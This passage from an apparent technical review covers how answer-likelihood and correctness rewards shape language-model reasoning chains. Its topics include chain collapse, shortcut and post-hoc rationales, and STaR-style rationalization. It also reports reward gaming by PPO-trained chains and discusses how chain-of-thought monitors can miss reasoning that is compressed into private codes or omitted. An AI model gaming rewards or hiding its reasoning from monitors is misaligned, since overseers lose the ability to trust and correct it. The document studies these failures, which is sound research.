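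The effect of the log-probability reward is harder to predict. This reward usually trains the reader at full strength to give the reference answer after whatever the writer produced, including odd words. That could teach the model to answer correctly despite the clutter, as the small models did in the high-temperature runs, or to treat the clutter as meaningful. To find out, researchers would have to train the same starting model separately under each kind of reward, compare versions with equal accuracy, and check legibility with human readers as well as language-model judges.

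## When the chain shrinks or stops affecting the answer

A chain can stay in plain English but stop affecting the answer. The reader is given both the question and the chain, and if it can predict the answer from the question alone, the chain no longer affects any answer-likelihood reward. The model may keep writing a chain that has no effect on the answer, or the chain may shrink to almost nothing during training, which is called chain collapse.

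### Why a reader may ignore the chain

If the reader gives the reference answer the same probability after every chain, each chain's score equals the average for its question. The chain term of the gradient depends on differences from that average, so it becomes zero, and training no longer favors a careful derivation over an empty remark. The answer term still trains the reader to predict the answer, and the reader can improve by relying on the question instead of the chain. That may be why Tang and colleagues got their best results on short answers with little or no weight on the answer term. They suspect that a large weight leads the model to memorize each answer regardless of the chain.

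The log-probability reward can even favor a reader that ignores the chain. Its objective J is lower than the log marginal likelihood unless every chain predicts the answer equally well, and ignoring the chain removes that gap. If the reader in the triangle example gave "30 cm" its overall probability of 0.586 regardless of the chain, J would rise from −1.33 to −0.53, although the model would answer no more accurately and the average probability reward would stay at 0.586. If the writer instead produced the sound derivation every time, J would rise further, to −0.04. The incentive to ignore the chain is therefore strongest while the writer can't reliably produce good chains.

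Researchers met a similar problem in variational autoencoders, an earlier kind of latent-variable model. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained one on text. An encoder network reads a sentence s and produces a distribution q(v|s) over vectors v. A decoder network then rebuilds the sentence, word by word, from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training maximizes

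E_q[ log p(s|v) ] − KL( q(v|s) ‖ p(v) )

The first term rewards reconstructing the sentence accurately. The second penalizes the encoder for moving away from a fixed prior p(v), which it must do for the vector to carry any information about the sentence.

In almost all of the straightforward runs, the encoder learned to output the prior for every sentence, so the vector carried no information. The decoder could do without it because it saw the true preceding words when predicting each word. Early in training, random variation in the vector also disturbed the decoder, which learned to ignore the vector. After that, almost no gradient passed between the two networks, so the encoder could not learn to send anything useful. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gives the usual name for this failure, posterior collapse.

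To remedy this, Bowman and colleagues began training without the KL term, introduced it gradually, and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. The autoencoder then had a test loss of 101 on a standard text collection, compared with 100 for a plain language model, and the KL term made up only 2 of the 101. When they hid all the preceding words, the autoencoder's loss was 125 and the plain model's was 135, and the KL term rose to 15. The decoder used the vector much more once it couldn't get the same information from the preceding words.

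In answer-likelihood training, the question gives the reader a similar alternative source of information, and a long answer gives it another. When a program scores a 200-token proof, the reader predicts each token given all the earlier tokens of the reference proof, which usually reveal a lot about the next one. A short answer such as "30 cm" offers little such help. The comparison therefore suggests that chains should lose their value first on long answers.

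The two cases also differ in where the failure starts. In posterior collapse, the encoder receives the sentence that the decoder must rebuild but stops passing that information on. The writer of a chain never receives the answer, so the failure starts with the reader. An ignored vector does no harm, but several hundred useless words between question and answer can make the answer harder to predict. When they do, training favors a shorter chain.

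### Chains of nine tokens

The table gives the average chain lengths, in tokens, that Kwiatkowski and colleagues recorded in their comparison of rewards. Besides mathematics problems with short answers, they used two datasets with mostly long answers: mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with responses. The counts include formatting markers, so a model trained without any chain still has a count of 5.

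| Model and data | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward | Mean token probability | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 470 | 9 | 34 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 225 | 10 | 14 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 59 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 314 | 320 | – |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 429 | 420 | – |

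On proofs, the log-probability reward reduced Llama's chains from 474 tokens to about 9. Training had in effect become supervised fine-tuning without a chain, and it reached the same perplexity as that method, 3.04. The few remaining tokens seem to have had no effect. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated the log-probability of the reference proof from a single chain, and again by averaging the probability over 32 chains. The two estimates would differ if some chains helped more than others, but they agreed to four decimal places per token.

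The probability reward kept chains long on proofs only because it was practically zero for every chain, so the model learned almost nothing. On Alpaca, where some answers are presumably short enough for this reward to be noticeably above zero, it shortened chains too. The mean token probability, which is the RLPR reward without its later adjustments, led to collapse on both sets of long answers. This reward has no logarithm, so the logarithm's extra incentive to ignore the chain can't fully explain the collapse.

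On MATH, by contrast, chains became shorter early in training under the log-probability reward and then recovered. The probability and correctness rewards did not cause this dip. Chains also helped far more on MATH than on proofs, since Llama was about three times as accurate with a chain as after fine-tuning without one.

The best-supported explanation for the dip is that, before training, the models already predicted reference answers better after shorter chains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this pattern among chains for the same question, on both proofs and MATH, using 1,000 chains from Llama for each of 100 problems. Training compares a chain only with others for the same question, so this correlation is more relevant than the one across all questions pooled, where length and log-probability were slightly positively correlated on proofs. When they used plain probabilities on MATH,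 the correlation within questions was slightly positive, which fits the absence of a dip under the probability reward.

The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after a chain it had generated. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a chain between the question and answer was unfamiliar input for the model, or that it put them too far apart. This explains why the chains shortened at first, but not why they failed to recover on proofs.

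Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses about that failure. The first is that long chains take longer to learn, because one reward for a whole chain gives little indication of which of its hundreds of tokens helped. Short chains would then do better only until long ones caught up. But this doesn't explain why the dip on MATH occurred with the log-probability reward and not with the probability reward, and it implies that forcing chains to stay long should help. The second hypothesis is that a long answer gives the model time to reason internally while it processes the answer's tokens. A short answer would have too few tokens for this, so the model would need a written chain. They propose testing this idea on datasets whose answers range from short to long.

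The comparison with autoencoders suggests a simpler possibility: the earlier lines of the reference proof already contain what the chain would have supplied. Answer length alone can't distinguish this from internal reasoning, but Bowman and colleagues' second remedy might. They suggest blanking out some of the preceding words, which removes information but leaves the model just as many tokens in which to reason. If useful chains then returned, the missing information would more likely be the reason.

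### Attempts to keep the chain

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent collapse in three ways. The first was the stronger KL penalty already mentioned, which kept chains long but made the reference answers less probable. In an autoencoder, the KL term penalizes an informative latent variable and so encourages collapse. In chain training, it penalizes departures from the starting model's behavior, which includes writing long chains, but it doesn't make those chains more useful.

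The second attempt was a penalty on short chains. It deducted a fixed amount for each token a chain fell short of a minimum of 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set the amount to roughly cancel the reward the model had gained by shortening its chains over the first 40 steps. The penalty also preserved length, but higher minimums gave worse predictions.

The third attempt used a warm start to get the model used to predicting answers after a chain. They collected chains from the untrained model and fine-tuned it to predict the reference answers that followed them, without training it on the chains. When they then applied the likelihood-based rewards, chains still shrank but mostly settled at 100 to 200 tokens, so unfamiliarity with chains had caused part of the collapse. But the perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning without chains. The model could have learned to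 predict the answers without using the chains, which would produce this result.

Tang and colleagues had more success on proofs with JEPO, which they used to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning without chains after the same number of passes through the data. Their final performance was also better. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this training lasted about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were larger too, so comparing the two studies doesn't show why their results differed.

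When Tang and colleagues cut the weight of the answer term to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model made much less progress, and when they removed the term, the model leveled off at a worse value. They suggest that a chain written before a proof tends to be a high-level outline, which leaves most of the work to the reader.

The lower loss doesn't establish that the model used the chain as an outline, though an outline could help with a proof. In each pass, JEPO trained the model to predict the same proof after each of four different chains, and Tang and colleagues note that changing chains add diversity to this part of training. This might reduce overfitting even if the chains contained nothing useful. A simple check would be to replace each chain with one written for a different theorem. If the model predicted the proofs just as well, the content of the chains would not explain the gain.

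### Two measures for chains that remain

A reasoning chain of several hundred tokens may contribute as little to the answer as a chain of nine tokens. Yu and colleagues measured this in models trained on correctness rewards, using one score for the chain's causal importance and another for its sufficiency.

For causal importance, they cut a chain of T tokens after its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. They record p_k, the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached from the full chain. The score is

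causal importance = (1/T) Σ_{k=1}^{T} JS( p_k , p_T )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities p_k and p_T. It is the average of their KL divergences from the midpoint between them. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the two are equal, to 0.69. The method builds on work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, who cut chains short to see whether a model's answers changed.

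In this example, the chain for the triangle question has four steps, each treated as one token. One model needs the chain to answer, and another memorized the triangle during pretraining. The probabilities of "30 cm" are invented.

| Chain up to and including | Model that needs it | Model that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| "Use Pythagoras's theorem." | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| "5² + 12² = 169." | 0.10 | 0.95 |
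| "The third side is 13." | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| "5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| *Causal importance* | 0.26 | 0.0003 |

The score also depends on where in the chain the answer becomes settled. If the first model added three steps of checking, with the probability steady at 0.96, its causal importance would fall from 0.26 to 0.15, even though its answer would depend on the derivation just as much. A one-token chain always scores zero, because the formula doesn't include the answer the model would give without a chain. If the model's whole chain for comparing 3/7 with 4/9 were the word "second", that word could determine the answer and still score zero. Cutting the chain short can also exaggerate its importance, since the model may never have had to answer mid-chain in training.

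For sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the model's final answer from the chain, which gives z′. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice, once from the question and z′ and once from z′ alone. Writing â for its answer,

sufficiency = 1 if â(x, z′) = â(z′), and 0 otherwise

They average this over many chains. Suppose a chain still reads "The third side is 13. Add 5, 12 and 13." after the deletion. The second model can reach 30 with or without the question, so the chain scores 1. If the chain reads "Find the missing side, then add all three", the model can answer only with the question, so the chain scores 0. The formula compares the two answers only with each other, so a chain that leads to the same wrong answer twice also scores 1. The choice of model made little difference, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97 with those from GPT-4o-mini.

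### Forty tasks under a correctness reward

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzles and exercises that a program can score. The tasks included small Sudoku grids, ciphers, geometry and matrix manipulation. They chose tasks on which the untrained model had some success but room to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples of each task and rewarded only the answer.

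Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so removing most of the chain would have little effect on the answer. Training didn't consistently improve or worsen the chains. Tasks that started with low scores tended to keep them, with a rank correlation between starting and final scores of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. These results are roughly what one would expect from a reward that depends on neither property.

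Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all tasks, accuracy gains correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57), but their correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

Some of the chains no longer contributed to the answer. On matrix problems, accuracy could improve while the chain turned into a general plan with no intermediate matrices. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, Qwen ended up writing a single sentence that said the player needed to find the right numbers. A Llama model trained on the same puzzle wrote only "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the required format. Chains can collapse under a correctness reward too, even though the same kind of reward left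 them long on MATH.

To test whether the chains had helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the models trained with chains. On tasks where at least one score was higher, the models trained with chains were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the truncation scores alone, because it doesn't force a model to answer in the middle of a chain.

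On eight of the tasks with low scores, the model reached higher accuracy when it first learned from a stronger model's chains. Chains can therefore help on these tasks, but the model had probably failed to find useful ones by itself. When the writer can't find useful chains, the reader gains little by depending on them.

Results varied with model size and task. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks. At 7 billion parameters, sufficiency generally improved, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. On the hardest MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. This accuracy gain was 45 points, so the 50-point threshold seen in the ReasoningGym results does not apply generally.

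The probability reward should produce similar results on tasks where only one answer string counts as right. For the log-probability reward, the nearest evidence comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues' MATH runs, which compared estimates based on one chain with estimates based on 32. For Llama, the gap between the two estimates was 0.11 nats per token under the log-probability reward and 0.65 under the probability reward. For Qwen, it was 0.05 and 0.74. The probability of the reference answer therefore varied less from chain to chain under the log-probability reward, which is consistent with that reward's incentive to ignore the chain. The smaller gap could mean that the reader relied less on the chain, but it could also mean that the chains had become equally useful.

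### When the task needs the chain

These results bear on Emmons and colleagues' reason for choosing hard questions, which is that a chain should be informative whenever the model can't answer without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) explains the reasoning. On this view, a monitor misses things because the model has already worked out its answer internally and writes the chain afterward as a rationalization. If the model needs the chain to reach the answer, that explanation doesn't apply, and the chain should be open to monitoring.

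The evidence partly supports this. Chains recovered their length on MATH, where the model answered poorly without them, and the chains that scored well in Yu and colleagues' tests were mostly on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy. So under both log-probability and correctness rewards, chains seem to last better when they improve the model's answers.

But the reader may need very little from a chain. On a question with four options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.25 to 0.96 takes less than two bits of information, which a single letter can supply. The chain has to contain more only if the network can't work out in one step which letter to write. The network then has to write down intermediate results and build on them, but a private code would work as well as English, and the chain can leave out anything the network can work out internally.

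*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports monitoring failures on chains that the models demonstrably needed to reach their answers, so rationalization can't explain the failures. It also distinguishes needing the chain to reach the answer from needing it to process whatever the monitor is looking for. In the triangle question with the mistaken note, for example, a model might need to write out its working to add the sides, but not to notice the note and decide to trust it. Deleting the chain would then change the answer, even though the chain could leave out the note. Expecting the chain to mention the note would require evidence that the model couldn't take the note into account without writing about it.

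Training can also remove the need for a chain. A model that at first cannot solve a type of problem without written steps may later learn a pattern that gives the answer directly. A test of whether a model needs its chain therefore applies only to that model at that stage of training, and developers would have to repeat it as training continued.

A chain that the model needs can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues print an example from the hard MATH problems to illustrate how training produced longer and more detailed reasoning. The problem is to find the area of a region, which is a square with diagonals of length 3. The chain describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area of 4.5.

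## Chains that reach the right answer for bad reasons

A shortcut rationale is a chain that raises the answer's probability without giving a sound reason for it. The model that called a square a triangle and still found its area had written one. Such a chain can be long and fluent, and the model may depend on it completely.

### What shortcut rationales look like and how they score

Some shortcut rationales state the answer immediately and then add filler. Others reach the right answer through false steps. A third kind is a readable argument for an answer that the model took from somewhere else, such as a note in the prompt. The table shows an example of each for the triangle question, with a sound chain at the top and a careless one at the bottom. The probabilities are invented.

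| Chain | Probability of "30 cm" | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| "The perimeter is 30. Right triangles have many useful properties." | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| "The longest side is always one more than the next longest, so it is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| The sound chain again, but with a note in the prompt that gives the answer as 30 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
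| "The third side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 31." | 0.03 | −3.51 |

The last chain uses the right method but makes a mistake in the final sum, and it scores far below all three shortcuts. The rule about the longest side is false, but it holds for triangles with sides 3-4-5, 5-12-13 and 7-24-25, so training would reward it on many textbook problems before it failed on an 8-15-17 triangle. The chain that accompanies the note matches the sound one word for word, so every step in it is true and reading it could not reveal that the model had copied its answer.

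Real models produce all of these kinds of chains. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes one that restates a question about where people gain knowledge and then gives the answer, "meeting", without justifying it. Phan and colleagues include one with two errors that cancel. The problem asks for the length of Samantha's last name, which depends on the length of Bobbie's, which in turn depends on the length of Jamie Grey's. The model counts the five letters in "Jamie" instead of the four in "Grey", then forgets to add two letters back to Bobbie's name, and still gets the correct answer, 7.

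Stating the answer early raises the expected reward only if the model is likely to be right. Suppose the reader gives the reference answer a probability of 0.99 when the chain has stated it, 0.001 when the chain has stated a different answer, and 0.50 when the chain contains only an empty remark. Under the log-probability reward, stating a guess then beats the empty remark only if the guess is right more than about 90% of the time. Under the probability reward, the guess needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. The log-probability reward therefore discourages an unsure model from guessing early, but it has no such effect when the model can see the reference answer while writing its chain, because the answer it states is then always right.

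### How often a right answer comes from bad reasoning

The share depends heavily on how easy the answer is to hit by luck. If a fraction s of a model's chains are sound and always succeed, and the rest succeed with probability c, then the share of right answers that come from bad chains is

(1 − s)c / [ s + (1 − s)c ]

When s is one half, this is 33% for yes-or-no questions, 17% for questions with five options, and about 0.1% when the chance of being right by luck is one in a thousand.

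Researchers have noticed this pattern. Zelikman and colleagues point out that on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, random guessing gets about 20% right and simple word-association heuristics about 30%. In their addition task, by contrast, wrong working almost always led to a wrong sum. They warn that yes-or-no questions yield many poor rationales, and they call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem. Phan and colleagues found right answers with wrong reasons much less often on grade-school mathematics than on their mostly multiple-choice tasks, and they give the same explanation. Neither group counted the cases, so the formula can indicate when the problem should be serious but can't estimate its size.

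When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to collect more successful chains, they also got more chains that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. On the addition task, the chains degenerated into meaningless text and the model stopped improving. Phan and colleagues sampled at an even higher temperature but did not have this problem on most tasks, which they attributed partly to starting with a stronger model. A model that usually reasons well produces fewer chains that reach the right answer by luck, so fewer pass the filter.

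People's approval is also a weak check. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of correct answers. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's chains above those of the untrained model, and 74% more likely to prefer them to explanations written by people. The comparison with human explanations is weak because those came from a dataset that repeats the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times. The workers also judged how well each text justified an answer they knew to be correct, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

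### STaR's rationalization, step by step

Without rationalization, STaR would learn only from questions that the model gets right, and it would eventually run out of new problems to learn from. In one published example of rationalization, the question is where a town's courthouse is likely to be, and the options include "capital city" and "center of town".

1. The model writes a chain from the question alone and picks a wrong option.
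2. The program puts the word "CORRECT" beside "center of town" and asks for another chain in the same style. The model writes that "the capital city is the location of the capital of a state" and concludes that the answer is the center of town.
3. The program compares the final answer with the reference answer. They match, so the chain passes.
4. The program removes the hint and fine-tunes the model to write this chain, followed by this answer, after the bare question.

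The next round repeats the process with the improved model as the writer, although each fine-tuning run starts again from the original model.

Such a chain is a justification after the fact, because the prompt contained the answer before the model began reasoning. Here the reasoning, if it supports anything, supports the wrong option. The filter is also weak because it only tests whether the model can copy a marked answer, which it can do after almost any text. An answer-likelihood reward would remove the hint and measure how probable "center of town" is after a sentence about capital cities. That test would probably have rejected this chain.

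Zelikman and colleagues found that some of these chains follow a template in which the answer must have certain properties, the marked option has them, and so it is the answer. They say this "resembles template-matching more than reasoning", since the model had just failed the same questions. In some runs they left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not forget how to use them. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, one such model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station", the recorded answer.

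### When a backward chain teaches a forward method

After training, a model receives only the question and has to write the chain before the answer. What it learns from a training chain therefore depends on whether it can produce each step from the question and the earlier steps. The chain's origin alone does not determine what the model learns.

One chain for the triangle works out that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13. Another subtracts the two legs from the perimeter, 30, to get 13. A model that knows the answer could write either, and both contain only true statements. Given a new triangle with legs of 8 and 15, a model trained on the first chain can square and add, but a model trained on the second has no perimeter to subtract from, so it has to guess one and argue backward from it. Knowing the answer did no harm in the first case because it only helped the model find a derivation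 that it can repeat without the answer.

Addition gives the best evidence that training with rationalization can teach a model to calculate. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J add numbers digit by digit, writing down each carry. The untrained model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round of training with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. When they later added longer sums to the training data, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on. A model that had only learned to justify known totals could not have solved them.

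The gains elsewhere were smaller.

| GPT-J trained by | CommonsenseQA | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the hinted chains made up about 8.5% of the training questions and came with a gain of 3.7 points. On mathematics they made up only 0.5%, and the run with rationalization also lasted ten more rounds, so its 0.6-point advantage is weak evidence that they helped. Both gains are in answer accuracy, so the rise on CommonsenseQA could come from better reasoning or from better use of cues that happen to predict the recorded answers.

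Zelikman and colleagues say that STaR amplifies the reasoning that leads to correct solutions on a given dataset, and that CommonsenseQA contains biases, including gender bias. If a stereotype predicts the recorded answer, a chain that relies on it passes the filter as easily as a sound one, whether the chain states the stereotype or gives some respectable argument instead. They write that chains that merely restate the question and declare the answer may be useful to the model but "read to us as opaque and unexplanatory".

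### Samplers that receive the answer

The latent-variable view gives a more exact account of what can go wrong. The training update calls for chains from the posterior, all of which the model might have written from the question alone. A model that reads the answer in its prompt writes from some other distribution, q(z|x,y), which may contain chains that the model would almost never write unaided. In principle, a weight can correct for this:

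weight = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y)

A chain that uses the answer to pull a number out of nowhere has a low p(z|x), so it gets little weight.

Phan and colleagues tried this correction while training the sampler and the model together, and it failed in two ways. Sometimes the chains shrank to nothing. Each chain's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and where the two distributions disagree, most of the ratios are a little below one. If a typical ratio is 0.98, a 20-token chain gets about 38 times the weight of a 200-token chain. The sampler and the model then learn to write shorter and shorter chains.

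Careful tuning could sometimes prevent this, but then the sampler stopped using the answer to guide its reasoning. It wrote what the model would have written anyway and added the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the sampler and the model was 0.61 nats over the whole chain up to the final answer, and 42.5 nats over the final answer. In an example about renovating a house for resale, the sampler calculates a loss of $10,000 and then gives the correct answer, 70000.

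Phan and colleagues' final method gives hinted chains a much smaller role. On the mostly multiple-choice tasks, a hinted chain serves as the first stored chain for each question, and the first success without a hint replaces it, so the hint's influence fades quickly on easy questions. On questions that the model never solves without a hint, a hinted chain that ended correctly stays in memory and the model keeps training on it, so any bad justifications last longest on the questions the model finds hardest. For grade-school mathematics, they dropped the hint because starting from hinted chains slowed learning and gave worse results. They suspect that seeing the answer sometimes leads the model to write untrustworthy explanations.

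A sampler can also learn from the answer without receiving it as input. For arithmetic, Hu and colleagues gave their sampler only the question and used the answer to compute its reward. Its chains could call a calculator that handles two numbers at a time. They compared this sampler, which was trained to match the posterior, with one trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward.

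| Numbers in the sum | PPO | Matching the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| 5 (none in training) | 5.6% | 40.7% |

The PPO chains earned high rewards but were spurious and lacked even valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the base model that supplied the likelihoods, which could not distinguish good rationales from bad ones. This is the clearest example here of a model gaming a likelihood reward. The size of the gap between PPO and the posterior-matching sampler is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues also seeded the sampler's training with 50 worked examples. Matching the posterior also does not remove shortcuts that predict the answer as well as sound chains do.

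### Removing the answer before scoring

The most direct fix for a chain that states its answer is to delete the answer wherever it appears and score what remains. "The perimeter is 30" becomes "The perimeter is", and the reader has to work out the answer. The sound chain becomes "5 + 12 + 13 =", which still makes 30 very probable. Yu and colleagues similarly delete the final answer when they measure sufficiency.

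Deleting the answer doesn't remove the false rule for the longest side, since "so it is 13" survives. It can also damage honest chains. If the answer to a problem is 5, deleting every 5 would wreck the calculation, and a chain that rules out four of five options has to name them, which gives away the fifth. If deletion is used in the training reward, it also rewards the model for writing the answer in a form that the program misses, such as "thirty" or "three tens". A crude filter like this could make chains less legible by pushing them toward private codes.

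In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed a gentler correction for testing explanations, not for training. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, and they called an explanation leaky if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone. They scored leaky and non-leaky explanations separately and averaged the two groups' scores, so a model could not earn a high score merely by revealing its answer. A training program could likewise compare leaky chains only with one another, but to sort them it would have to run the reader an extra time without the question. Many good derivations would also count as leaky, because a complete argument lets the reader predict the answer from the chain alone.

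### Scoring steps against a reference chain

In *P2S* (AAAI 2026), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argue that rewards based only on the answer's probability can lead models to take shortcuts that rely on flawed logic. Their method adds a reward for individual steps. The model first receives the question and the reference answer and writes several candidate chains. The program then discards malformed chains, removes the answer from the prompt, and selects the chain that makes the answer most probable as the reference chain.

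The program then cuts each chain that the model writes unaided into steps of equal length. For each step except the last, it measures how much the text so far raises the log-probability of some remaining part of the reference chain, compared with a masked version of the same text. The last step's score is the log-probability reward. The chain's total is an average of these scores, weighted toward later steps. Zhong and colleagues call this the path faithfulness reward, but it measures agreement with a reference chain, not whether the text describes what led the model to its answer.

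They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and had three language models judge its final answers. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, accuracy averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.6% for RLPR and 63.3% for VeriFree. On medical questions, accuracy was 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for RLPR and 21.8% for the untrained model. They did not check whether the steps behind correct answers became sounder, so the results support the method's accuracy but do not test the claim about shortcuts.

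There are reasons to doubt that claim. The program picks its reference chain by the log-probability reward, so in the triangle table the chain that states 30 would score higher than the sound derivation and become the reference. The step reward applies only when every chain in a group has failed. Otherwise the program uses the answer reward alone, and a chain with false steps and the right answer receives full credit. The design addresses a different problem, helping a model learn from questions it can't yet solve.

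The results depend heavily on the choice of reference chain. When Zhong and colleagues picked it at random from the candidates, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, below the 68.4% they got with no step reward. The method also takes more compute, because the number of extra model runs grows with the number of candidates plus the square of the number of steps.

### Labelling each step true or false

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, leave the chain as it is and treat the truth of each step as the unobserved variable. For a chain of N steps, a label v is a list of N entries, each true or false. With the reference answer known, the program looks for the labels with the highest value of

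p(v|x,z) · p(y|x,z,v)

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels on the steps. The second is the probability it assigns to the answer given the chain and the labels. The search flips one label at a time, always accepts a flip that raises the product and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. Kim and colleagues then train a model to predict the labels without the answer, so it can check chains on new questions.

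The table shows the share of correct labels for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, next to the best result from simply asking the model, with the answer supplied.

| Task | Best prompting method | Search over labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 69% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% | 93% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70% | 75% |

On the logic puzzles, the trained checker did about as well without the answer as the search did with it. Mathematics was harder, probably because the errors the researchers inserted carry forward into later steps, and flagging a wrong sum doesn't supply the right one.

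These tests mostly used correct chains that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Such errors usually make the right answer less likely, and the method relies on this. For example, if marking the step in the chain "5 + 12 = 17" as wrong raises the probability of "30 cm" from 0.02 to 0.50, the answer is 25 times as likely under the correct label. But marking the false rule about the longest side as wrong might lower the probability of 30 from 0.96 to 0.80, which is slight evidence for the wrong label. The model can still flag the rule if it has learned enough geometry, but without help from the known answer. Step labels are therefore weakest on chains that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Kim and colleagues caution that performance can depend on the kinds of errors and that naturally occurring ones need more testing.

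A chain's steps can all be true without supporting its answer. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model writes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree". The statement is true and the answer is right, but the statement gives no reason for the answer. A checker would have to test whether each step supports the conclusion as well as whether it is true. Even that check would pass a flawless derivation written when a note had already given the answer away.

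### Filtering and the questions it loses

A stricter filter on hinted chains could remove the hint, then keep a chain only if it still makes the answer probable and the model might plausibly have written it from the question alone. The courthouse chain would probably fail the first test, and the chain that subtracts the legs from 30 would fail the second. Neither test needs another model or a human judge.

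The second test mostly rejects chains for the hard questions that rationalization was meant to reach, because if the model would readily write a chain unaided, it would probably have found that chain without the hint. Even STaR's lenient filter leaves some questions with no usable chain. These made up about 20% of the grade-school training problems when Phan and colleagues ran their own version of STaR, compared with about 1% under their method, which keeps drawing new chains. Continued sampling recovers many of those questions without showing the model any answers, but it also gives the model more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

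## Objectives that make the chain carry the answer

Filters and step labels work on chains that the model has already written. A developer can also change the reward so that a chain scores higher when the answer depends on what the chain contains. Subtracting the score the model could have achieved without the chain is the most obvious change, but it does almost nothing. Hiding the question from the reader does change which chains training favors, as does scoring the model's own answers, which vary from chain to chain, instead of one fixed reference answer.

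### Subtracting a baseline

The log-probability reward gives a chain full credit even if the model could have guessed the answer from the question alone. It seems fairer to reward only the improvement, log p(y|x,z) − b, where b is the log-probability of the reference answer with no chain, or after a chain from the untrained model. This difference looks like a measure of the information the chain adds.

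For any one question, however, b is the same for every chain, so the sound triangle chain scores 0.65 nats more than "This is a well-known triangle" both before and after the subtraction. Like any baseline, b also leaves the expected update unchanged.

In the Markovian training of Viteri and colleagues, the baseline cancels exactly. Their reward for a chain z is

R = log p(y|z) − log p₀(y|z₀)

where the untrained model p₀ writes z₀ and then predicts the answer from it. Each batch contains many chains for one question but only one z₀. The program then subtracts the batch's average reward from each R and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The second term is in every R and in the average, so it disappears, and any other number in its place would produce the same update.

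A baseline does matter in some designs. RLPR sets negative improvements to zero, so all chains below the baseline get the same reward. A baseline also matters when a program compares rewards across questions. In one variant, Viteri and colleagues trained only on chains whose reward was well above the running average. Without a baseline, that rule would mostly have picked chains for easy questions. If b were computed by the model being trained and the gradient passed through it, the model could increase its reward by getting worse at answering without a chain.

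### Hiding the question

Viteri and colleagues' reward changes preferences through p(y|z), which replaces p(y|x,z) because only the writer of the chain sees the question. The table shows the effect on four reasoning chains about a triangle, using invented probabilities of "30 cm".

| Chain | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | 0.96 | 0.95 |
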